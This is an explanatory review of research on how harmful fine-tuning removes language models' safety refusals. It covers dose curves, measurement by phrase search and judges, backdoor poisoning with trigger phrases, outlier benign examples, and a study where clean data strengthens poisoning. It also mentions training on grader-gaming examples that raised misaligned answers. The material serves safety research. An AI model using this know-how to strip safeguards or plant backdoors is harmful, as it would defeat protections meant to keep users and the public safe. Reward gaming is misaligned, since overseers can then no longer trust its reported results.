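# Is safety training lost gradually or all at once under harmful fine-tuning?

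## What safety training adds and how its loss is measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. Before releasing one as a chatbot, developers usually give it safety training so that it refuses dangerous requests, such as for help with a fraud or a weapon. Harmful fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that answer dangerous requests, can undo this, so that the model starts to answer other dangerous requests too. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that ten examples can be enough.

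Whether the loss is gradual or sudden is less settled. Refusals might decline a little with every example, or they might hold and then collapse. They might also decline smoothly, but over so few examples that the decline looks like a collapse. The answer matters to companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because periodic tests will catch a slow decline but may miss a sudden one. The question is hard to settle partly because studies use the word "safety" for different measurements.

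### How a model comes to refuse

Before safety training, a model is pretrained on a huge body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, including a dangerous one, but it already refuses some harmful requests. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to three models that had only been pretrained. Llama-3-8B refused 48% of them, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 97.5% for the base version of a Qwen model, perhaps because developers now put safety examples into the pretraining text. Safety training therefore raises a refusal rate that is already above zero, so a model that refuses almost nothing after harmful fine-tuning has probably lost more than safety training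 added.

In the supervised stage, developers show the model requests together with the answers they want. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

L = α · Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(ordinary request, helpful answer)

Here ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, which is small when the model gives the desired answer a high probability. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much refusing counts. The second sum keeps the model useful on ordinary requests, and a large α makes the model safer but less useful on them.

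The model is then usually trained on preferences, learning from comparisons between answers. *RISA* (2026) traces this method through InstructGPT, for which OpenAI fitted a reward model to people's rankings of outputs and then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers with a high reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and learns directly from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. For safety, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes pairs in which a refusal is preferred and the supervised model's own reply is rejected. Its developers tried refusals written by people but abandoned them because the model assigned them a low probability, and training it on them inflated the refusal rate and damaged other abilities. Refusals that the model generated when instructed to refuse caused neither problem.

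A test that counts only harmful answers will miss excessive refusal of harmless requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found that Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B each answered 0.4% of a set of translated harmful requests unsafely. But Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, while GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8%, although human raters doubted that all of these requests were harmless.

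### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Every one of these stages changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how probable it makes each next token. Fine-tuning changes them again. Qi and colleagues write it as a search for a change Δθ to the weights θ of the safety-trained model, one that minimises

Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where uᵢ is the user's message in example i, sᵢ the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and aᵢ the answer the model should learn. The sum runs over the training examples alone. It has no term for any other request, so nothing in it holds refusals in place elsewhere.

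Training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes which change in the weights would lower the loss on that batch fastest, and shifts the weights in that direction. Each shift is a gradient step, and the learning rate sets its size. An epoch is one full pass through the examples. The smallest attack that Qi and colleagues ran on Llama-2-7b-Chat used ten harmful examples in batches of ten for five epochs, which is one step per epoch and five in total. A hundred examples under the same settings take fifty steps.

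Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to a weight matrix W. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, used LoRA at rank 16, meaning that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this reduces the number of trained values from 16.8 million to about 131,000. With either method, an experimenter can save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Testing a series of checkpoints gives a curve rather than only a before-and-after comparison.

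### How a safety test works

Researchers usually test the model by giving it a fixed list of harmful requests. HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues built from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, has 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories such as malware, fraud and privacy violation. AdvBench has 520, though *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of them were nearly identical to others on the list. The attack success rate (ASR), which some papers call the harmfulness rate, is the share of requests that the model answers harmfully.

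Researchers commonly use one of two methods to decide whether an attack succeeded. The simpler one is to search each answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every answer without one as a success. The other is to have a second language model judge the answer. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the usage policy, the request, the answer and a rubric from 1 (the model refuses) to 5 (it does everything the user asked). Their harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

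The two methods make different errors. In one case, a user asked a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for a scientific-looking article linking vaccines to autism, and the model wrote one that reviewed the evidence and found no link. The article contained no refusal phrase, so the search counted it as harmful, while the judge scored it 1. In another case, the model gave instructions for a cyberattack and added that such attacks are illegal. The search counted this answer as a refusal because "illegal" was on its phrase list, while the judge scored it 5.

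Errors like these can change the shape of a curve. After training on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 77%, 80% and 91% of HEx-PHI prompts according to the phrase search, so the rate seems to keep rising. According to the judge, the rates for the same three models were 89%, 87% and 92%, which is nearly flat.

Lee and colleagues compared a search for refusal phrases with Llama Guard, a classifier that labels answers safe or unsafe, on 91,090 answers to harmful requests. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 answers, and in 92% of those cases the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. Fewer refusals therefore do not necessarily mean more harmful answers. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) likewise found that harmful fine-tuning cut refusals sharply under every defence it tested, while a harm score based on counting certain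 words sometimes fell. The paper attributes this mismatch to the word count and uses a moderation model instead.

Judges also differ from one another. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight evaluators to the same answers from two models under a prompt-based attack and got ASRs from 1.9% to 7.7%. On a single 1–5 scale, counting only scores of 5 as successes, instead of scores of 3 and above, lowered the ASR from 4.6% to 1.3%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automated judges often did little better than chance on 6,642 answers that people had labelled. The sample was a hard one, because one automatic judge had already counted every answer in it as a successful attack.

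These errors matter more for the present question if their rates change during fine-tuning. Suppose a judge catches a fraction t of harmful answers and wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless ones. If the true ASR is a, the measured ASR is f + (t − f)a. When t and f are constant, this compresses the curve vertically, but a straight line stays straight and a jump stays a jump. If t and f change as fine-tuning changes the model's style of answering, the measured curve can bend where the true curve does not.

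### What runs across the graph and what runs upwards

On the horizontal axis, researchers have plotted the number of harmful examples, their share of a mixed dataset, the number of gradient steps, and the distance the weights have moved (the size of Δθ). *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) plots harm against both the share and the number of steps. These quantities don't convert into one another at a fixed rate. Qi and colleagues increased the number of examples from ten to a hundred and the number of steps from five to fifty together on Llama-2, so their comparison cannot separate their effects. Doubling the learning rate roughly doubles the distance per step without changing the number of steps.

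The effect of a change to a model on refusal can depend as much on the direction of the change as on its size. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) shifted a model's internal state (its activations) along several directions that increase refusal, without changing the weights. Refusals rose steeply along some directions and gradually along others.

There are more options for the vertical axis. Attack success rate (ASR) is the most common, and some studies plot behaviours other than refusal, such as honesty. A finer measure is the probability of refusing. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) measures this by taking a fixed seven-token refusal sentence and summing the log-probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. Across 658 pairs of original and rewritten prompts, rewriting raised this sum from −24.5 to −8.4 on average, which corresponds to a roughly ten-million-fold increase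 in probability. The phrase search had detected no refusals in the answers to the rewritten prompts. Even at −8.4, the sentence has a probability of only about 0.02%, so the search can miss a large change. The probability measure can also miss refusals, because it tracks only one wording.

Internal signals come from the network's activations. Huang and colleagues track how far these drift from the activations of the safety-trained model. Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original model's activations, and applied it unchanged after harmful fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples cut the refusal rate from over 90% to zero. The chance that the probe ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one was about 96–97% before and 89% or higher after. Safety therefore appears to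 collapse when measured by refusals but hardly changes when measured by the probe. However, the probe's ranking is weak evidence that any safety survived, because models with no safety training separate the same requests almost as well.

### Three shapes

The dose, x, is the quantity on the horizontal axis, and f is the quantity on the vertical axis. At doses x₁₀, x₅₀ and x₉₀, f has completed 10%, 50% and 90% of its total change. The width of the transition is x₉₀ − x₁₀.

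A loss is graded if its width is at least x₅₀. For example, a straight line starting from zero has a width of 1.6 times x₅₀. A loss is smooth but steep if its width is much smaller than x₅₀, say under a quarter of it, and measurements inside the transition find intermediate values that recur in repeat runs. A loss is threshold-like if f barely changes below some critical dose and nearly all the change then falls between two neighbouring measurements, however closely they are spaced, down to a single example or gradient step. The numerical cutoffs are conventions, and some curves will fall between them.

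Telling a threshold from a steep slope takes closely spaced measurements. If a loss had x₁₀ at 45 examples and x₉₀ at 55, tests at 10 and 100 examples would show everything intact and then everything gone, as they would for a true threshold. If the first test comes at 10 examples and the model already fails it, the loss could have had any of the three shapes.

A network's token probabilities vary continuously with its weights, so they cannot jump when plotted against how far the weights have moved, although the text the model produces can change abruptly.

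### One prompt and the average over prompts

In an invented example, a model can only refuse or comply with each of ten prompts. Its refusal probability starts at 53% for prompt 1 and is three percentage points higher for each later prompt, reaching 80% for prompt 10. Each gradient step lowers all ten probabilities by one percentage point. The experimenter sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's choices, to zero, as Qi and colleagues did, so the model always gives its more probable response. If a tie counts as compliance, prompt 1 flips to compliance at step 3, prompt 2 at step 6 and prompt 10 at step 30.

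| Gradient step | Refusal probability, prompt 4 | Response to prompt 4 | ASR over the ten prompts | ASR if all ten start at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | refuses | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 56% | refuses | 20% | 0% |
| 12 | 50% | complies | 40% | 0% |
| 18 | 44% | complies | 60% | 100% |
| 24 | 38% | complies | 80% | 100% |
| 30 | 32% | complies | 100% | 100% |

Prompt 4 goes from refusal to compliance in one step, as does every other prompt, but the average rises ten points every three steps. The underlying probability falls at an even rate. In the last column it falls at the same rate, but all ten prompts reach 50% together at step 15, so the average jumps from 0% to 100%. Whether an ASR curve is gradual or abrupt can therefore depend only on how much the prompts differ in when they flip.

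If the model instead sampled its responses in proportion to their probabilities, the expected ASR for the original ten prompts would rise only from 33.5% to 63.5% over the same thirty steps, and the set that starts at 65% would show no sudden jump.

*Intent Laundering* found that AdvBench contains many near-copies of the same requests. A model being fine-tuned will tend to switch from refusing to complying at about the same step for all rewordings of one request, so a list full of them can produce a steeper average curve than the same number of unrelated requests.

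## Experiments that vary the number of training examples

The simplest way to draw a dose curve is to fine-tune copies of one model on different numbers of harmful examples and give them all the same safety test. Qi and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, both now long out of date. They trained each copy for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then tested it on HEx-PHI with the GPT-4 judge.

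| Harmful examples | ASR, GPT-3.5 Turbo | ASR, Llama-2-7b-Chat | Gradient steps, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0 |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% | 5 |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% | 25 |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% | 50 |

In GPT-3.5 Turbo, nearly the whole rise in attack success rate (ASR) had happened by the smallest number of examples tested, and the dip at 50 examples amounts to only six answers out of 330. The rise is a little more visible in Llama-2, where ASR was 50% after 10 examples and had leveled off by 50, with the results for 50 and 100 examples differing by a single answer. The intermediate value at 10 examples counts against a threshold that all requests cross together, but it doesn't rule out a separate threshold for each request.

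As the last column shows, the number of gradient steps increased along with the number of examples, so Llama-2's rise from 50% to 80% could come from either. With a hundred examples, the number of steps seems to matter little, because changing the number of epochs hardly changed the result. Another experiment in the same work shows that it matters a great deal with only ten. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that trained the model to take on an obedient persona but had no explicitly harmful content, and varied only the number of epochs.

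| Epochs on the same ten examples | ASR, GPT-3.5 Turbo | ASR, Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 54.2% |
| 5 | 49.1% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 87.3% | 68.2% |

Ten examples can therefore leave GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals almost intact or remove almost all of them, depending on the number of epochs. Its curve is also the closest to a gradual loss in the 2023 data. With linear interpolation between the points and the tenth epoch taken as the end, the ASR completes 10% of its rise at about 3.1 epochs, half at 4.7 and 90% at 8.9. The rise from 10% to 90% thus takes 5.8 epochs, longer than the 4.7 epochs needed to reach the midpoint. Llama-2 lost more than half of its refusals in three gradient steps on the same examples. However, the two columns aren't on the same scale, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service let users choose the number of epochs but not the learning rate or the batch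 size.

### One prompt, many updates

The smallest number of training examples used so far is one. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained fifteen models of 7 to 20 billion parameters on a single request for a fake news article. The models came from six families, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. GPT-OSS-20B's ASR rose from 13% to 93% on Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harmful request, even though the training request was fairly mild and belonged to only one of them.

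Training on one prompt can involve many updates, so losing safety after one example does not show that it was lost all at once. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, so the prompt comes without an example answer. The model writes eight answers, a second language model scores them, and the update makes the better-scoring answers more probable. The updated model then writes eight new answers, and the cycle repeats. Several processors worked on copies of the prompt at once, and training typically ran for between one and ten epochs. Supervised fine-tuning on ten examples repeats the same ten texts, whereas this method keeps producing new, scored texts from a single prompt. The scores provide much of the information that more examples would have supplied.

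Russinovich and colleagues also repeatedly halved the set of training prompts for three of the models, from the full set down to 1.56%, and finally trained on a single prompt. Their measure, the ASR multiplied by the share of general ability that the model kept, stayed high throughout. Across all fifteen models, it averaged 81% with the larger set and 79% with one prompt.

This curve is nearly flat partly because a stopping rule based on the scores determined when each run ended. Runs on the larger set usually needed 0.1 to 1.5 epochs, and runs on one prompt needed more. The experiment therefore varied the diversity of the prompts and let the amount of training adjust. It is good evidence that diverse prompts are unnecessary, but it doesn't show how little training is enough or whether refusals decline gradually or all at once.

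### Sweeps with a fixed number of steps

A cleaner design keeps the dataset size constant and varies how much of the data is harmful. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 10, 25, 50 or 100 were harmful. Every run takes the same number of steps per epoch, which removes the confound in the 2023 experiment. They repeated the sweep at five learning rates and tested the models after each of five epochs.

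Harmfulness generally rose with the number of harmful examples, the learning rate and the number of epochs. When all three were low, the attacks did similarly little damage, and when all three were high, they all did close to the maximum damage. One attack clearly outdid another only at intermediate settings. The pattern is S-shaped, with harmfulness flat at low and high settings. Ten harmful examples in 5,000 could bring harmfulness close to the maximum if the learning rate and number of epochs were high enough.

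An S-shaped curve is weak evidence that safety is lost suddenly, because any score with a minimum and a maximum will flatten at both ends if the doses cover a wide enough range. How sudden the loss is depends on the width of the middle section. The effect of a given increase in dose also depends on where the model starts on its curve. When Murphy and colleagues raised the harmful share of the data from 2% to 100%, harmfulness rose by about 50 percentage points in Gemini 1.5 Flash but by only 10 to 20 in Gemini 2.0 Flash, because the newer model was already closer to the maximum at 2%. For the other large commercial models in the study, such as GPT-4.1, the standard dose was 100 harmful examples at a 2% share, which gives only one point on each model's curve.

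Another experiment that varied the share of harmful examples suggests that ASR rises more slowly as the share grows. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) hid harmful content inside otherwise ordinary training examples. Standard fine-tuning produced an ASR of 31.8% when 1% of the examples contained harmful content and 51.5% when 5% did, so a fivefold increase in the share raised the ASR by a factor of about 1.6.

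### Count or share

In both of these sweeps, the share of harmful examples in the data rose along with their number. If the loss of safety training depends on the share, a company can protect a model by diluting suspicious data with clean data, but dilution won't help if the loss depends only on the number.

Some arithmetic helps here. In plain gradient descent, each step moves the weights by the learning rate η times the average gradient over a batch of B examples. A harmful example with gradient g therefore contributes (η/B)·g each time the model sees it. If the data contain n harmful examples and training lasts E epochs, their total push on the weights is roughly

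E · n · (η/B) · g

The push from the harmful examples doesn't depend on the number of clean examples. The clean examples have their own gradients, which may strengthen refusals, weaken them or leave them unchanged.

Suppose the experimenter fixes the number of steps T instead of the number of epochs. The model then sees T·B·s harmful examples, where s is the harmful share, and the push becomes

T · s · η · g

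Now the share matters, not the count. Part of the disagreement about count and share may therefore come from what each experiment holds constant. The sum is only a first approximation, because g shrinks as the model learns the examples and because the common optimiser AdamW rescales its steps in a way that breaks the proportionality.

Experiments with a fixed number of epochs do suggest that the number of harmful examples matters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one epoch to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase followed them. The training data combined varying numbers of these poisoned examples with varying amounts of harmless data. The attack success rate on requests with the trigger depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and very little on the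 amount of harmless data.

They found the same in pretraining, on a much larger scale. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size 250 documents were enough, even though the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A hundred documents were not enough, so the effect appears somewhere between 100 and 250. That range is too wide to tell whether the effect appears abruptly at a threshold or increases steeply.

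These results may not carry over to the general loss of refusals, because Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only with the trigger. For every poisoned example, their fine-tuning data also contained a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The training therefore maintained refusals of requests without the trigger while the model learned an exception to them. The number of harmful examples may well affect the learning of an exception differently from the loss of refusals altogether.

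One of their side results is relevant to the ten-example experiments. When they continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total before the backdoor worked. The arithmetic above predicts no such difference. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, so ten examples in one batch have less effect than ten spread across ten batches. If so, neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share of the data fully determines the effect.

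*Safety Offset Learning* separately varied the number of altered examples and their share of the training data on Llama-3.2-3B. The altered examples are harmless requests reworded so that the model is inclined to refuse them, paired with their original helpful answers. The attack success rate (ASR) comes from a phrase search of the model's answers to AdvBench prompts, and the last column shows a judge's average score.

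| Altered examples | Ordinary examples | Altered share | ASR | Harm score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 general instructions | 10% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 300 | 700 general instructions | 30% | 15% | 1.42 |
| 500 | 500 general instructions | 50% | 15% | 1.40 |
| 700 | 300 general instructions | 70% | 30% | 1.48 |
| 900 | 100 general instructions | 90% | 72% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | none | 100% | 94% | 2.47 |
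| 1,000 | 1,000 dialogue summaries | 50% | 86% | 1.86 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 maths problems | 50% | 81% | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 dialogue summaries | 33% | 96% | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 maths problems | 33% | 56% | 1.53 |

Three of these runs have an altered share of 50%. With 500 altered examples the ASR was 15%, and with 1,000 it was 81% or 86%. That looks like a victory for the count, but the ordinary data changed too. The general instructions came from Alpaca, the same collection from which the altered examples derive, while summaries and maths problems look quite different. The harm score also fell in every diluted run, and the maths problems held it down more than the summaries did. Clean data has some effect here, then, and the effect depends on what the data is. (Refusal examples are another matter. Qi and colleagues found that mixing them in lowered the ASR sharply.)

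The curve in the top six rows differs from all the earlier ones. The ASR was 4% without altered examples and rose to only 15% with 500. About 70% of the total rise came between 700 and 1,000 examples, so the steep part is at the end rather than at the very start, as it was for Llama-2. The ASR passed through 30% and 72% on the way up, so the rise was steep but not a single jump, at least at a spacing of 200 examples. These results were measured after 1,000 gradient steps. With intermediate numbers of altered examples, the ASR had spiked earlier in training and then partly fallen back.

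### Clean data that strengthens the effect

Adding clean data can also strengthen the effect, although in the experiments above it weakened the effect or left it unchanged. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

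Training on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German, so the extra gradient steps that come with more data don't explain the result. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean lists, produced German in at most 4% of answers, so the original number of poisoned lists wasn't simply too small. The rate of German answers can also rise and then fall as the poisoned share grows. When Clarke and colleagues fixed the total at 30,000 lists and varied that share, the rate was zero with no poisoned lists, peaked at 58.7% with a share of 30%, and returned to zero when every list was poisoned.

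A second experiment, closer to safety, trained a model on mixes of poisoned and clean examples. The poisoned examples showed the model gaming the grading of small tasks, under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing the grader. The clean examples were the model's own normal answers to similar tasks under an ordinary system prompt. Before training, 4.3% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under the grader prompt were misaligned, meaning broadly harmful or hostile. The rate was 6.7% after training on poisoned examples alone, and 15.7% when 20% or 27% of the examples were poisoned. Under the ordinary system prompt, it stayed at around 4%. Every run used 970 examples and the same number of steps, so extra training cannot explain the difference. However, the effect is small, and each figure is the highest rate a run reached at any point.

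Their explanation is that poisoned examples are ambiguous on their own. The task and the trigger (the name Michael, or the grader prompt) always appear together, so the model can attach the new behaviour to either, and attaching it to the task takes a smaller change. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the thing that predicts it. Clarke and colleagues put this into a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. The fraction of the behaviour that appears on prompts with the trigger comes out as

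L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c set how strongly the penalty discourages attaching the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76.

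The formula also implies that clean data cannot make up for too few poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones give L = 0.25 and 100 give 0.06. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B began to learn the behaviour at about 500. L varies smoothly with every quantity in the formula, though an experimenter who tested a few widely spaced counts might well call 500 a threshold. The regression is a simplification, and it does not explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

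These results don't show that adding ordinary data makes a typical harmful fine-tuning attack stronger. The effect vanished in all nine settings when Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the number lists, and it also vanished when they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning needs no trigger, and its examples do plenty of damage on their own. But the experiments do show that a lower share of harmful data doesn't always mean less harm. A company that fine-tuned a test model on only the suspicious part of a customer's data could find almost nothing wrong, even if the full dataset would make the model harmful.

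### Benign data

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. In 2023 Qi and colleagues trained their two models for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of roughly 50,000 general instructions with answers, and on Dolly, a similar set of about 15,000. Alpaca raised the ASR from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% in Llama-2. Ten harmful examples had raised it to 88.8% and 50.0% in the same models. By these figures, benign data weakens refusals far more slowly than harmful data, and to a lesser degree.

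Later work suggests that this may not always hold. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for five epochs on either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, and tested the resulting models on HEx-PHI.

| Model and method | ASR before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
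| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

When the same model is trained on the same harmless data, the loss of refusals appears sudden under full fine-tuning (first row of the table) and slow under LoRA (second row). Full fine-tuning did all its damage within 100 examples, which take 25 gradient steps. Under LoRA, refusals were intact after 100 examples but weaker after 5,000. Guo and colleagues also ran 500 and 1,000 examples, on a version of Llama-3.1 with extra safety training, and describe the loss of refusals under LoRA as gradual.

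Full fine-tuning at these settings damaged the model's general knowledge. Llama-3.1's score on MMLU, a test with four options per question, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With LoRA it never fell below 65%. The slight decline in ASR between 100 and 5,000 examples in the first row therefore probably doesn't mean that the model recovered any safety. A model that has lost most of its knowledge may be unable to write an answer that a judge would count as harmful. Qi and colleagues offered the same explanation in 2023 for their finding that extra epochs on Alpaca did not reliably increase harm.

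The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning also explains some of the disagreement between studies. *Safety Offset Learning* used LoRA and found that plain Alpaca data barely affected safety. After 300 steps, Llama-3.1-8B had an average harm score of 1.13 on AdvBench, where 1 is the minimum. This result fits the second row of the table much better than the first.

The choice of benign examples can matter more than their number. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) searched Alpaca and Dolly for outliers, examples that would change the safety-trained model unusually strongly if it were trained on them. It then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 of these and compared average harm scores on HEx-PHI.

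| Training data | Harm score (1–5), Alpaca | Harm score (1–5), Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| The whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 outliers | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The model scored 1.18 before fine-tuning and 3.55 after fine-tuning on a hundred openly harmful examples. A hundred well-chosen harmless examples did about as much damage as the harmful ones, and more than the entire datasets that contained them. The rest of the data must have diluted or counteracted their effect, which is evidence against the idea that only the number of examples matters.

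Guo and colleagues dispute how much the choice of examples matters. They reversed the selection method of Guan and colleagues to pick the hundred Alpaca examples least likely to do harm. Full fine-tuning on these still gave ASRs of 62% to 71% in three versions of Llama-3.1, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. The two findings are compatible if selection makes a large difference only where random examples do little. In Llama-2, random examples had no measurable effect, so choosing outliers could make a large difference. In Llama-3.1 under harsh training, almost any hundred examples were enough to produce a high ASR. It is unclear why the two models respond so differently to random data.

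*Safety Offset Learning* tests more directly what determines how much an example weakens safety training. It reworded each of 100 Alpaca instructions in four ways, each more likely to be refused than the last, and kept the answers the same. It then trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on each set of 100 for the same 250 steps. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four sets. After training, its average harm score on AdvBench was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively, compared with 1.00 for the original wording. Each set was run only once, but harm rose with the initial refusal rate, as expected.

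On this account, the effect of a training example depends on how much it conflicts with what the model would have done. A typical Alpaca example involves almost no conflict, because the model would have followed the instruction anyway. The conflict is nearly at its maximum for harmful examples; in the same work, Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of the requests in a harmful dataset before training on it. This would explain why ten harmful examples can damage safety training more than 50,000 ordinary ones, and why a few unusual harmless examples can do about as much damage as harmful ones. It doesn't explain why a hundred random Alpaca examples were so destructive under full fine-tuning, though the size of the change to the weights may have been enough in that case.

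Benign data usually erodes safety training more slowly than harmful data, and tends to need far more examples to do the same damage. The evidence that harmful data also reaches a higher level of damage is weaker. Llama-3.1 reached 75% on a hundred random benign examples, not far below the 80% that Llama-2 reached on a hundred harmful ones, though the models and the judges were different. These experiments give no reason to think that the shape of the curve depends on whether the data is benign, since Alpaca produced both an early plateau and a slow climb, depending on the training method. The early plateaus are still hard to classify as gradual or sudden, because most of the loss had already happened by the smallest dose tested, which was ten examples for Qi and colleagues and a hundred for Guo and colleagues.

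## Experiments that test a model after every few training steps

Most of the sweeps over example counts tested the models too late to see refusals disappearing, but checkpoints from the first few gradient steps can show it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples in batches of 64, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. They tested it on the 330 HEx-PHI requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The attack success rate (ASR) was 1.5% before training, 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

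### The six steps in detail

In percentage points, more than half of the rise came between steps 2 and 4, which looks like a jump. But percentages compress changes near 0% and 100%. Log-odds stretch those changes out again. For an ASR of p, the log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p))

so 22.4% becomes ln(0.224 / 0.776) = −1.24, and 50% becomes 0. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is as large a move as going from 50% to 67%.

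| Gradient step | Harmful answers out of 330 | ASR | Rise in percentage points | Log-odds | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.5% | – | −4.18 | – |
| 2 | 74 | 22.4% | 20.9 | −1.24 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 252 | 76.4% | 54.0 | 1.17 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 290 | 87.9% | 11.5 | 1.98 | 0.8 |

In log-odds the largest move comes in the first two steps, and nothing special happens in the middle.

One reason to prefer log-odds is that they relate directly to the scores a language model gives every possible next token, which it converts into probabilities. If only two openings were possible, one refusing and one complying, the log-odds of complying would equal the difference between their scores. Training that shifted the scores at a steady rate would therefore move the log-odds in a straight line, while the percentage followed an S-shaped curve. A straight line in log-odds from 1.5% to 87.9% would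 pass through 10.6% at step 2 and 48.2% at step 4, with rises of 9, 38 and 40 percentage points. Unequal rises like these are therefore not evidence that safety training was lost suddenly.

The log-odds have their own weakness, since the starting value rests on only five harmful answers. With nine, the log-odds would have moved slightly less in the first two steps than in the next two. The 2023 experiments on the same model and requests found one harmful answer before training, and another test in the 2024 work found none, which makes the log-odds minus infinity. So it isn't certain that the largest move came first. It is safer to conclude that the change between steps 2 and 4 was not unusually large compared with the change before it.

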